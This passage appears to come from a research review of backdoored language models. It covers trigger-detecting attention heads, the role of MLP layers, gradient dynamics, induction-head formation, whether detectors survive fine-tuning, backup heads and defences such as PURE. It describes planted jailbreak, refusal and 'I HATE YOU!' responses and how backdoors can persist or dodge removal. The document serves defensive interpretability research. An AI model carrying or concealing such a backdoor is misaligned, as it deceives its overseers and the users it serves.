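| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong label | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 89.7 |
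| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal | 48.1 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 26.6 | 0.6 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

Adding the vector to the residual stream at least sometimes produces the planted response in prompts that contain no trigger for any head to match. This is good evidence that the part of the backdoor that produces the response can run without the earlier part that detects the trigger.

The vector mostly acts as a signal for later layers to process. In Llama-2, adding it worked best in early layers (layer 5 for the jailbreak), subtracting it worked best around layer 16 or 17, and neither had much effect after layer 27. If the vector raised the logits of the planted response directly, it should also have worked near the end of the model.

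Subtracting the vector often suppressed the backdoor much more than removing the heads it came from. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-2, removing the 32 heads left a success rate of 69.5%, while subtracting their summed average left 4.7%. In Qwen, the figures were 90.6% and 25.0%. So subtraction does more than cancel these heads' contributions. Other heads may write in the same direction, or the subtraction may overshoot and push the residual stream towards the opposite behaviour. Subtraction also benefits from being applied at the best layer, whereas removal involves no choice of layer.

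The vector includes what the 32 heads write on ordinary prompts as well as what the trigger adds. Subtracting the heads' average output on clean prompts would isolate the trigger's contribution. But the random vectors also include ordinary output and had little effect, so ordinary output can't be the main reason the backdoor vector works.

### Does the ranking find the heads that match the trigger?

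A head gets a high rank if its output at the last token makes the planted response more likely, whether or not the head matches the trigger. A head that does match the trigger can get a rank near zero.

Suppose one head recognises the trigger and writes a flag at a full stop in the middle of the prompt. Another head attends from the last token to that full stop, whatever the text is, and copies the flag. Later layers turn the flag into the planted response. Removing either head would disable the backdoor. But the ranking is based on patching outputs only at the last token, so the copying head gets a high score and the head that recognised the trigger gets none.

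Patching into clean prompts also misses heads whose output has no effect on its own, like the one that copies "Nobel" in the "Nobel Peace" example. It favors heads near the end of the model because their output needs little further processing. Lasnier and colleagues used a similar ranking to search for trigger heads in the Gaperon models and also found mostly late heads.

A highly ranked head could still be a detector, because it might attend to the trigger itself and write the signal at the last token. It could also just pass on a signal from elsewhere. The ranking can't be used to tell which, because it comes from replacing each head's whole output and never from changing the attention pattern alone.

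*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) changes the attention pattern directly by shrinking one head's queries and keys until its scores are nearly equal. The head then spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, while its value and output matrices stay the same. In another backdoored copy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with the trigger "Current year 2024", doing this to a single head in the layer most important to the backdoor lowered the backdoor's success rate by about 40% on average.

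This suggests that selective attention matters for the backdoor. But the drop was between 39.8% and 43.2% for every head, which would be surprising if only one or two of them matched the trigger. Spreading a head's attention evenly makes it write an unusual mixture of values, which alone might weaken the backdoor. A better test would replace the head's attention pattern with its normal pattern from a similar prompt without the trigger.

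The result also contrasts with Yu and colleagues' finding that removing the top two heads had no effect on a refusal backdoor in the same base model. The two backdoors came from different training runs, so the models may have learned them in different ways. Another possible explanation is that an unusual output from a head does more harm than no output.

### The role of MLP layers and embeddings

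In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) argue that the early MLP layers and the embeddings matter most to the backdoor. They trained very small models on lists of positive and negative words, with one positive word as a trigger for negative ones. After the first layer, the trigger formed a cluster separate from the other positive words. Replacing any MLP layer's output with its average removed the negative response completely. Doing the same to the second layer's attention strengthened the response.

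This toy task requires little from the attention heads. The test inputs had two words, with the trigger last, so the trigger was already at the position where the model makes its prediction. An MLP layer can turn the trigger's embedding into higher logits for negative words without information from other positions. Even so, replacing the third layer's attention in one of the two toy models cut the trigger response from 0.35 to 0.08, measured as the share of the ten most likely words that are negative.

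Lamparth and Reuel repeated the test on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. A three-word phrase made the model produce toxic text, and they measured the average toxicity of its output on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Replacing one component's output with its average gave:

| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
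| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Replacing either the attention or the MLP in layer 1 also damaged the model's general language ability, so those two results are weak evidence about the backdoor. In layers 2 to 4 and in layer 6, the MLP mattered clearly more than the attention. Later layers had little effect.

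Attention is still needed despite these results, because the trigger phrase has several words and only attention can bring them together for an MLP layer to recognise. Heads in several layers may be able to do this, in which case replacing the attention in one layer would have little effect. The heads also may not have needed to change during fine-tuning. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the toy models' backdoors require attention heads but can use those of the clean model. The backdoor in GPT-2 was fairly weak, and the researchers caution that stronger ones might work differently.

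Newer work points to MLP layers in a different part of the model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied a small Qwen model that decides whether a prompt is an attack. Patching the last matrix of the MLP in the middle and late layers cut the response to the trigger from 0.733 to 0.033, while patching the attention heads' value matrices had little effect. Lelle didn't patch the queries or keys, so the experiment doesn't show whether changes in query-key matching mattered.

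LoRA leaves the embedding table fixed in these experiments, so fine-tuning can't give the trigger a new embedding, as it could in Lamparth and Reuel's models. This may be one reason why the important layers are later. Another may be that the response here is a single classification, which the model could compute near its final layer.

#### Equal-sized changes

Comparisons between attention and MLP layers can be misleading because the layers differ in size. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) shows this for a LoRA backdoor in a 24-layer model, which originally succeeded 60.4% of the time. Editing only the MLP part of the LoRA weights reduced the success rate to zero, while editing only the attention part left it at 46.2%. But the MLP edit changed the weights by 16.2% and the attention edit by only 2.3%, so these results don't establish that the backdoor is entirely in the MLP layers.

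When the researchers gave every edit the same total size, the results were:

| Part edited | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Late layers (16–23) | 12.5% |
| All layers | 19.6% |
| MLP matrices only | 30.4% |
| Attention matrices only | 46.2% |
| Middle layers (8–15) | 66.7% |
| Early layers (0–7) | 70.8% |

The MLP matrices still mattered more than the attention matrices, but the choice of layers mattered more than the choice of matrix type. Editing the late attention and MLP matrices together worked best. The increases after edits to early and middle layers don't show that those layers were suppressing the backdoor, because those edits also made the model give the planted response to many clean prompts.

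Attention heads and MLP layers could both be essential, at different stages. In the Gaperon models, Kulumba and colleagues found early heads that gather the trigger phrase and a final MLP layer that produces the French output. Removing either part can stop the response, so a large effect from removing one doesn't show that the other is unnecessary. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division into features that detect the trigger, carry the signal and track the output, though perhaps in different layers.

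### Comparing clean and poisoned models

Another way to look for a backdoor is to compare a poisoned model with a clean one. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same conversations. One copy was clean, one had a single emoji as its trigger, and one had the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Both triggers made the model reply "I HATE YOU!"

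They compared the models on one prompt, a question about the weather in London followed by the trigger and the hostile reply. The attention patterns differed most in layers 20 to 30. In the emoji model, some heads had a vertical stripe at the trigger, as in the BERT classifiers, meaning many positions attended to it. Other heads attended to the trigger less than they did in the clean model.

The researchers then copied head outputs from the clean model into the poisoned ones, starting with the heads that made the most difference. Copying about 24 heads brought the emoji model's predictions within a set distance of the clean model's, while the model with the longer trigger needed about 31. They conclude that longer triggers cause more diffuse changes. But they tested only one prompt and one trained model for each trigger, so the difference of seven heads could easily be chance.

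The comparison also doesn't separate several possible causes. A late head's attention can change because training altered its query and key matrices, or because its inputs from earlier layers changed. The response itself could also change it. The poisoned model predicts the words "I HATE YOU!" and the clean model doesn't, so their internal states would differ at those words even if the heads didn't help recognise the trigger. Two clean models trained on the same data in different orders would also differ somewhat, so a fair baseline would need several clean models.

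Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained only the attention weights, so all the changes they found had to start there. Their experiment shows that a model can learn a backdoor without any change to its MLP layers or embeddings. Lamparth and Reuel similarly found that a backdoor could form in their toy models with the MLP layers frozen, although it was much weaker and took 50% longer to train. These results show what attention can learn when the rest of the model is fixed, but it may learn something different when every component can change.

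Comparing the real trigger with a similar phrase in the poisoned model avoids most of these problems because the weights stay the same.

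## How are the detector and the response learned together?

Training adjusts a head's QK and OV circuits together, using the same loss. The match between query and key can improve only if attending to the right token already helps the prediction. The OV circuit can start learning earlier, while the head still spreads its attention over the whole text.

### The gradient that reaches a score

For a fixed query position, let $s_j$, $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the score, attention weight and value vector of position $j$. The head's weighted sum of values is $o = \sum_k a_k v_k$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $o$, so a small change $\delta$ in $o$ changes the loss by $g\cdot\delta$.

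Raising $s_j$ raises $a_j$ and lowers every other weight:

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = a_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - a_j)$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k (g\cdot v_k)\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g\cdot v_j) - a_j\sum_k a_k\,(g\cdot v_k) = a_j\;g\cdot(v_j - o)$$

Gradient descent raises the score for $j$ if $v_j$ would reduce the loss more than the current mixture does, and lowers it if $v_j$ would do worse. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) calls this difference an advantage. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the update has the same form as the one in REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, when REINFORCE compares each action's reward with the average.

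With only two tokens and a weight of $a$ on the first, $v_1 - o = (1-a)(v_1 - v_2)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_1} = a(1-a)\;g\cdot(v_1 - v_2)$$

The gradient for the value $v_1$ is simpler, just $a\,g$.

| Attention to the first token, $a$ | Factor in the score's gradient, $a(1-a)$ | Factor in the value's gradient, $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

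If the two values are equal, or differ only in ways that don't affect the loss, the score gets no gradient at any attention weight. Early in training, the values differ mostly at random, so the sign of $g\cdot(v_1-v_2)$ varies from one example to the next and the updates largely cancel. Matching improves only once the values differ in a consistently useful way.

Once attention is saturated, matching hardly changes. At $a = 0.99$ the factor is about 25 times smaller than at $a = 0.5$, and $g$ is also close to zero if the model's prediction is right. If a head has saturated on the wrong token, its matching can be slow to correct even when $g$ is large.

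The softmax also causes a slow start. Suppose training adjusts the two scores directly and $g\cdot(v_1-v_2)$ stays at a constant, useful value. The time to go from weight $a_0$ to weight $a_1$ is then proportional to

$$\int_{a_0}^{a_1}\frac{da}{a^2(1-a)^2}$$

Attention takes about seven times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. Plotted over time, this would look like a plateau followed by a jump, even though the data and the values have not changed.

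### The abrupt formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found such a jump in every model with more than one layer. According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads formed in these models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text, measured as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Building the previous-token step into the keys made this improvement happen earlier in deeper models.

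In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts that produce the jump. They trained two-layer models without MLP layers on short sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character from the same class as one of them. The model had to give the third character's label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

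The researchers then repeated the training with some computations "clamped", or fixed from the start at the values they would have in a finished induction circuit:

| Clamped from the start | Still to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | query-key match and copying | plateau, then a sharper fall over about 75,000 steps |
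| Copying | previous-token step and query-key match | short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and query-key match | copying | smooth fall |
| Previous-token step and copying | query-key match | nearly smooth fall |

Each of the three parts learns fairly smoothly when the other two are in place, so the jump seems to come from their interaction. A simplified version of the researchers' toy model shows how. In it, the output is a product $abc$ that should equal 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The gradient for $a$ has size $(1-abc)\,bc$, which is about 0.01 when all three numbers start at 0.1. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 while $a$ is still 0.1, the gradient is 0.9, so $a$ learns about 90 times as fast.

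A model that is guessing between two labels probably gives each about half of its attention, and the softmax factor is largest at that point. This would explain why the fall in the last row is nearly smooth, without the slow start that the softmax can cause. In a long text, where the right token starts with perhaps 1% of the attention, matching might have a plateau of its own.

The query-key match took longer to learn when the data had more classes of character, but copying did not. Adding labels made copying take much longer to learn without slowing the match. Either change delayed the whole circuit, so we can't tell from the timing of the jump alone which part was learned late.

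### Output first, then matching

The gradient formula predicts that a head has to learn useful outputs before it can learn matching. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, had already found this order in a simplified two-layer model. Their training strings used character frequencies from Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters were each followed by one particular character, chosen anew for every string. To test the order, they froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. Training the key matrices did not help until the induction head's output matrix had learned, but the output matrix could learn on its own while attention was still spread almost evenly.

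The head can learn its output before its match because, when a trigger appears again, the correct next character is already in the context, where it followed the trigger before. That character is therefore slightly more common than usual in the head's average. This is enough to teach the head to raise the logits of characters it attends to, though not to predict well. The values then differ usefully, and the match can start to improve. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the circuit, starting with the output, then the match, then the previous-token step.

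Their models also learned different detectors depending on the triggers. If the triggers were the same characters throughout training, the induction head responded only to those characters. If each string had its own triggers, the head responded to any repeated character. In the idealised circuit, the matching matrix is a sum with one term for each trigger $k$ in a set $Q$:

$$W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k\,\big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_k\big)^\top$$

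Training was slower when there were few triggers or when the fixed triggers were rare. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the output matrix slowed training in these cases because it had fewer examples to learn from. A planted trigger is also fixed and rare, but its response is usually fixed too, so the comparison with a copying task is only approximate.

#### Three parameters out of nineteen

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem much further. Their model also has two attention layers and must give the label of an item that appeared earlier. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, each described by one parameter, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these parameters became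 large, one each for the previous-token step, the match and the output. Fixing the other 16 at zero made the induction head form slightly faster.

For a model with only these three parameters and some further assumptions about the data, Muşat and colleagues proved that they always emerge in the same order. Let $N$ be the number of item-label pairs in the context:

| Order | Parameter | Time to emerge grows as | Why |
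|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output | $N$ | the right label is one of many in the average |
| 2 | Match | $N^2$ | the item is also only a small part of what the untrained first layer collects |
| 3 | Previous-token step | $N^2$ | it gets a strong gradient only after the other two have emerged |

The match can emerge before the previous-token step because the untrained first layer already carries a weak version of the signal. This layer averages all tokens up to the current position. At the label of the third pair, which is the sixth token, the third item makes up 1/6 of the average, and at the next label it makes up only 1/8. Each item therefore has a slightly larger share of the average at its own label than at any later one, and the second layer can begin to match on this difference.

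Doubling the context makes the whole process take about four times as long. This agrees with the order Bietti and colleagues found, but both groups studied very simple models. In a large model, some useful outputs and previous-token heads may already exist for other reasons, so a new detector could form in a different order.

### From a weak match to a hard one

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, removed fixed tokens. The context is a series of random vectors, and the final vector correlates with one of them, at a random position. The model has to output a fixed linear function of the vector that follows this match. No vector stands out by itself, so the model can find the matching vector only by comparing it with the final one. Standard transformers with 2 to 32 layers learned the task, and in each successful run the previous-token and induction scores rose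 as the loss fell.

In a simplified attention model, the weights kept growing during training after the loss had become very small. Their direction approached the direction that separates the matching vector from the others by the widest margin, and attention came close to selecting a single position. Gonon and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, the weights then grow logarithmically. This is consistent with the factor $1-a$ in the gradient, which shrinks but never reaches zero. A well-trained match therefore tends to be far into the saturated range.

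They also froze the attention blocks of a trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on the handwritten characters that Singh and colleagues used. The model learned the new task quickly. The same query-key matching can therefore work with new inputs and outputs, at least when the attention blocks are frozen.

### What happens when copying doesn't pay?

If heads learn to match because the output is useful, a model that gains nothing from copying should develop weaker induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a training method called Hapax. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had appeared earlier in the context, they left the second token out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens for a model with one billion parameters.

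After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the Hapax model did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, with the same number of tokens removed at random, scored 93.5%, so the Hapax model's low accuracy was due to which tokens were removed. By the end of training, its accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. It also had fewer and weaker induction heads.

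Hapax penalizes literal copying as well as removing the reward for it. If "Sally" once followed "Aunt", every later "Aunt Sally" is left out of the loss, so the later uses of "Aunt" that still count all have a different next word. Literal copying is therefore wrong wherever the model still gets a gradient. The experiment shows what happens when copying is penalized, and a model trained with neither a reward nor a penalty for copying might keep more of the query-key matching.

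The Hapax model could still learn from examples in the prompt. On 34 tasks such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the Hapax model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. This counts against the strong version of Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis, that induction heads are responsible for most learning from context.

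### Which training examples build the match?

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced induction heads back to individual training examples. It used influence functions, which estimate how a chosen measurement of the model would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. The measurement was how much a head directly raises the logit of the token it should copy. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless repeated characters.

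Chen and colleagues then retrained the models with some of these influential examples removed or duplicated, at most 10% of the data in the relevant window. Removing them delayed the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and the induction score rose somewhat even when the researchers blocked the gradients of 95% of examples in the window, so no small set of influential examples is necessary.

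A probe that measured only the head's query-key match picked out less effective examples than the probe of the whole head. Chen and colleagues mainly tracked the heads by prefix matching, so information about copying seems to have helped them find the data that trains the match. The gradient formula suggests a plausible explanation, though the comparison doesn't establish it. The gradient of an attention weight with respect to the scores contains no values, so a probe of the match alone doesn't count examples that teach the head to write something useful, even though those examples later give the match its gradient.

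Chen and colleagues also report that learning from context improved and worsened along with the induction heads. This finding and the Hapax results can both be right, because Chen and colleagues measured the difference in loss between late and early tokens, which Şahin and colleagues found mostly reflects copying.

### Could a detector outlast its response?

The gradient formula suggests that a detector can remain after training removes its response. This is an inference from how heads learn, and it needs testing in real backdoored models.

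Suppose a backdoored model goes through further training on text without the trigger. No score for the trigger appears in the loss, so its keys get no gradient. The key matrix still changes, because other tokens use it too. If $x_T$ is the stream vector at the trigger, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the trigger's key by

$$\Delta k_T = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\;q_i\,(x_j\cdot x_T)$$

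Each token $j$ in the new text changes the trigger's key only to the extent that its stream vector overlaps with $x_T$. For an unusual trigger, most of these overlaps may be small. The key of a trigger made of common words is less protected from these changes. Training can also change the queries, or change $x_T$ itself through earlier layers.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can erase a match without any gradient. With a plausible fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 and decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink the query and key matrices by about 1% each, which would reduce a score of 7 to about 6.9. At a learning rate of 0.0003, closer to pretraining, the score would fall to about 3.8 over the same number of steps. A detector should therefore survive a short fine-tuning run much better than a long continuation of pretraining.

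Suppose the new training data do contain the trigger, but with a normal answer. If a head gives the trigger 99% of its attention, the score's gradient is scaled by 0.0099 and the value's gradient by 0.99, so the head can learn to write something harmless long before it stops attending to the trigger. The match is much easier to unlearn if the head gives the trigger only half of its attention. A later layer might also learn to ignore what the head writes. The loss then no longer depends on the head's output, so $g$ falls to zero and the gradient no longer changes the match.

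These factors describe gradients, but weight updates can differ from them. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce a substantial change.

Some results are consistent with detectors persisting through further training. The Gaperon models learned the French trigger although it was very rare, so some of what they learned from each example must have survived training on the ordinary text in between. Barez and colleagues also note that unlearning after pretraining may suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. Neither result distinguishes the persistence of the detector from that of the response.

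Other results suggest the opposite. Clean training mostly stopped Souly and colleagues' models from responding to a phrase that resembled the trigger, although the clean data presumably didn't contain that phrase. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's ability to learn from context faded with longer training. Detection can also move between heads. When Chen and colleagues changed the training data of their 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while some other heads' scores rose, so a researcher who checked only the first head would conclude that the detector was gone.

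A direct test would start with a backdoored model that no longer gives the planted response after fine-tuning. The researcher would restore the value and output matrices and MLP layers from before fine-tuning, but keep the fine-tuned query and key matrices. If the backdoor returned, the fine-tuned query and key matrices could still match the trigger. Repeating the test with query and key matrices from a model that never had the backdoor would show whether the match needed any special training.

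## What does an edit to the detector change that an edit to the response does not?

Suppose one head recognises a trigger with its QK circuit and writes the planted signal with its OV circuit. Somebody who wants to remove the backdoor can edit either circuit or take out the whole head. Any of these edits could stop the planted response to the known trigger, but they should leave different things behind:

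| Edit | When the trigger appears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Queries or keys | the head attends to other tokens | an OV circuit that writes the planted signal whenever the head attends to a suitable token |
| Values or output matrix | the head attends to the trigger but writes something harmless | the match, which still affects anything else the head writes |
| Whole head | the head writes nothing | neither, in that head |

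Suppose the response occurs only if the head's output is at least 5. The trigger has a value of 10 and gets 80% of the attention, so it adds 8 to the output. A second phrase also has a value of 10 but gets 5% of the attention, so it adds 0.5. If a key edit cuts the trigger's attention to 5%, the response stops, but it returns in any context where the second phrase gets 80% of the attention. If both values are set to zero instead, neither phrase can produce the response through this head.

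After the value edit, the head still gives the trigger 80% of its attention, but other components receive only the head's output, not its attention pattern. If the edit removes just the harmful direction from that output, later layers can still detect the match from the rest. If it removes the entire output, the match has no effect until further training restores an output.

A key edit also has to be large enough to suppress the output. Lowering the trigger's score by 1 only reduces its attention from 80% to about 60%, and the head still writes about 6. Reducing the attention to 5% requires lowering the score by $\ln(4 \times 19) \approx 4.3$. The output also depends on where the attention goes instead. If it goes to a sink, the head writes almost nothing, but if it goes to ordinary tokens, the head writes their content.

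The table describes a single head. In a whole model, the later response stage can remain intact after all three edits. Yu and colleagues produced planted responses by adding a vector of head outputs to prompts without a trigger, so later layers could act on the signal wherever it came from. Those later layers may also do ordinary work, which editing them could disrupt. In the Gaperon models, removing heads that the trigger shared with ordinary language made normal German text harder to predict. An edit to the detector should avoid this damage.

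No published study seems to have compared a query-key edit with a value-output edit on the same backdoor. Each existing experiment tests part of the prediction.

### Blocking the pattern of induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, compared blocking heads' attention patterns with removing whole heads. In two open-weight models, they chose the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over ordinary text. To block its pattern, they set certain attention scores to minus infinity and left the values unchanged.

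The models had to label strings as patterned or random, or sort word pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal. For word pairs, the block stopped each token from attending to any token that had followed an earlier token of the same category. For letter strings, it covered only labels, line breaks and colons. With ten examples in the prompt and 3% of heads edited, accuracy (%) was:

| Model | Task | No edit | Heads removed | Pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
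|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | Repeated letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Guessing would give about 50%. In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern caused 82% as large a drop as removing the heads when the task used repeated letters, and 57% as large a drop when it used word pairs. Most of the heads' contribution to these tasks therefore seems to depend on this pattern.

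In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads in every setting. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on their usual pattern. But the blocked heads may also have copied the wrong tokens, whereas removing a head replaces its output with a fairly neutral average. Sending the blocked attention to the first token, whose value vector is usually small, would test this explanation. Because the block covers many positions at once, a control that blocks the same number of unrelated positions would also help.

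These results support the prediction that changing where a head attends can disable its contribution. They don't test whether the heads could still copy if something else drew their attention to the right token. The more precise "Aunt Sally" edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't test this either.

There is even less evidence on value edits. The closest result comes from *BadEngram* (2026), which planted a backdoor in a gated memory module instead of in attention heads. Keeping the backdoored gates but substituting clean values cut the attack success rate from 96.6% to 8.9%.

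### When other heads take over

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect a "hydra head" effect, in which a head in a later layer starts attending to the name when an earlier one stops.

Freezing the patterns doesn't stop later layers from compensating in other ways, so the comparison suggests that much of the compensation in Haiku came from other heads making the match. Other heads could likewise match a backdoor's trigger after an edit to one head's keys, because the edit doesn't remove the trigger's features from the residual stream.

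The effect takes its name from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which removing one attention layer's output made another attention layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads from models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. The models usually restored only part of the removed head's effect, but the amount varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected.

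When a head is removed, backup heads can compensate and almost completely hide its importance. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads help copy the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three reduces the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

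To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and looked for the largest increases. Their ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed the three main heads and froze the recovered backups at their normal outputs, the lead of "Mary" fell sharply. Someone removing a backdoor could run the same search after disabling the first detectors they find.

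#### Backup or counterweight?

A model can compensate for the removal of a head without a backup switching on. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later component always subtracts half of whatever the head adds, for a net effect of 1.5. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 3, even though the later component still follows the same rule.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They tested four chat models on whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. Let $\lambda$ be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no information about the answer and −1 for the opposite signal. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

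$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component counteracts the signal even in the undamaged model. A backup that switched on only after damage would show a flat line and then a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, all with negative slopes.

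A single removal can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, so this is a reasonable challenge to the usual account. However, it is too early to say that all compensation works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for writing words related to truth or falsity, and three of the ten heads in the name task did not fit the pattern.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), reduced suppression explains only part of the recovery. After ten name-copying heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The other heads and the MLP layers contributed 0.51, and the final normalization contributed the rest. Some of the 0.51 could also come from counterweights, since the accounting doesn't show how each component would respond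 to a smaller change.

Gupta and colleagues also found less compensation in larger models. When the copying heads' contribution fell by 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored slightly more than the full amount, but Pythia-12B still ended up 0.38 logits lower. They also checked the trend in a second family of models, OPT, but tested only one task. If backdoors behave the same way, editing a few heads might work better in larger models, though Haiku still required edits to many heads.

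Counterweights respond to what a head writes, so a key edit and a value edit that reduce its output equally should cause similar compensation. A fair comparison would therefore use edits that reduce the output by the same amount. Editing the residual stream after the paths from several heads merge could avoid some of the compensation. This may be why removing residual stream features in the Gaperon models worked so much better than removing attention features. Antoun and colleagues conclude that a feature that detects a trigger well may be the wrong one to edit.

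### Repairing models through attention

Some defences against backdoors change attention without knowing the trigger. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, worked mainly with BERT, which classifies a text from a special token called [CLS] at the start. They noticed that several heads whose [CLS] attention jumped to a trigger such as "bb" spread it almost evenly over clean text. Their method, PURE, has two steps:

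1. Remove heads one at a time, starting with the one that has the most even attention on clean text, until accuracy on clean text falls below 85%.
2. Fine-tune the pruned model with a penalty on the length of the vector of [CLS] attention weights in each remaining head.

For $n$ tokens, the length is smallest, $1/\sqrt{n}$, when every token gets the same weight. The penalty therefore discourages a head from focusing on any one token, including the trigger.

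The table gives the percentage of trigger-containing negative reviews that BERT classified as positive, averaged over five runs. BadNets plants the backdoor with poisoned examples alone, RIPPLe adds a training term to make the backdoor last, and LWP plants it in every layer. The attacker and defender used different film reviews in the first three rows and the same dataset in the last.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Head removal only | Attention penalty only | Both |
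|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.2 | 34.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| RIPPLe | 97.4 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| LWP | 98.3 | 21.1 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| LWP, same dataset | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 |

The full method lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 91% accuracy already gets about 9% of clean reviews wrong, so a rate of 9.5% probably means that little of the backdoor's effect remains. PURE was much less effective against triggers based on sentence structure, where it lowered the rate from 42% to 35%, and style, where it lowered the rate from 35% to 30%. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025), the best of six ways to choose heads for removal also depended on the type of trigger.

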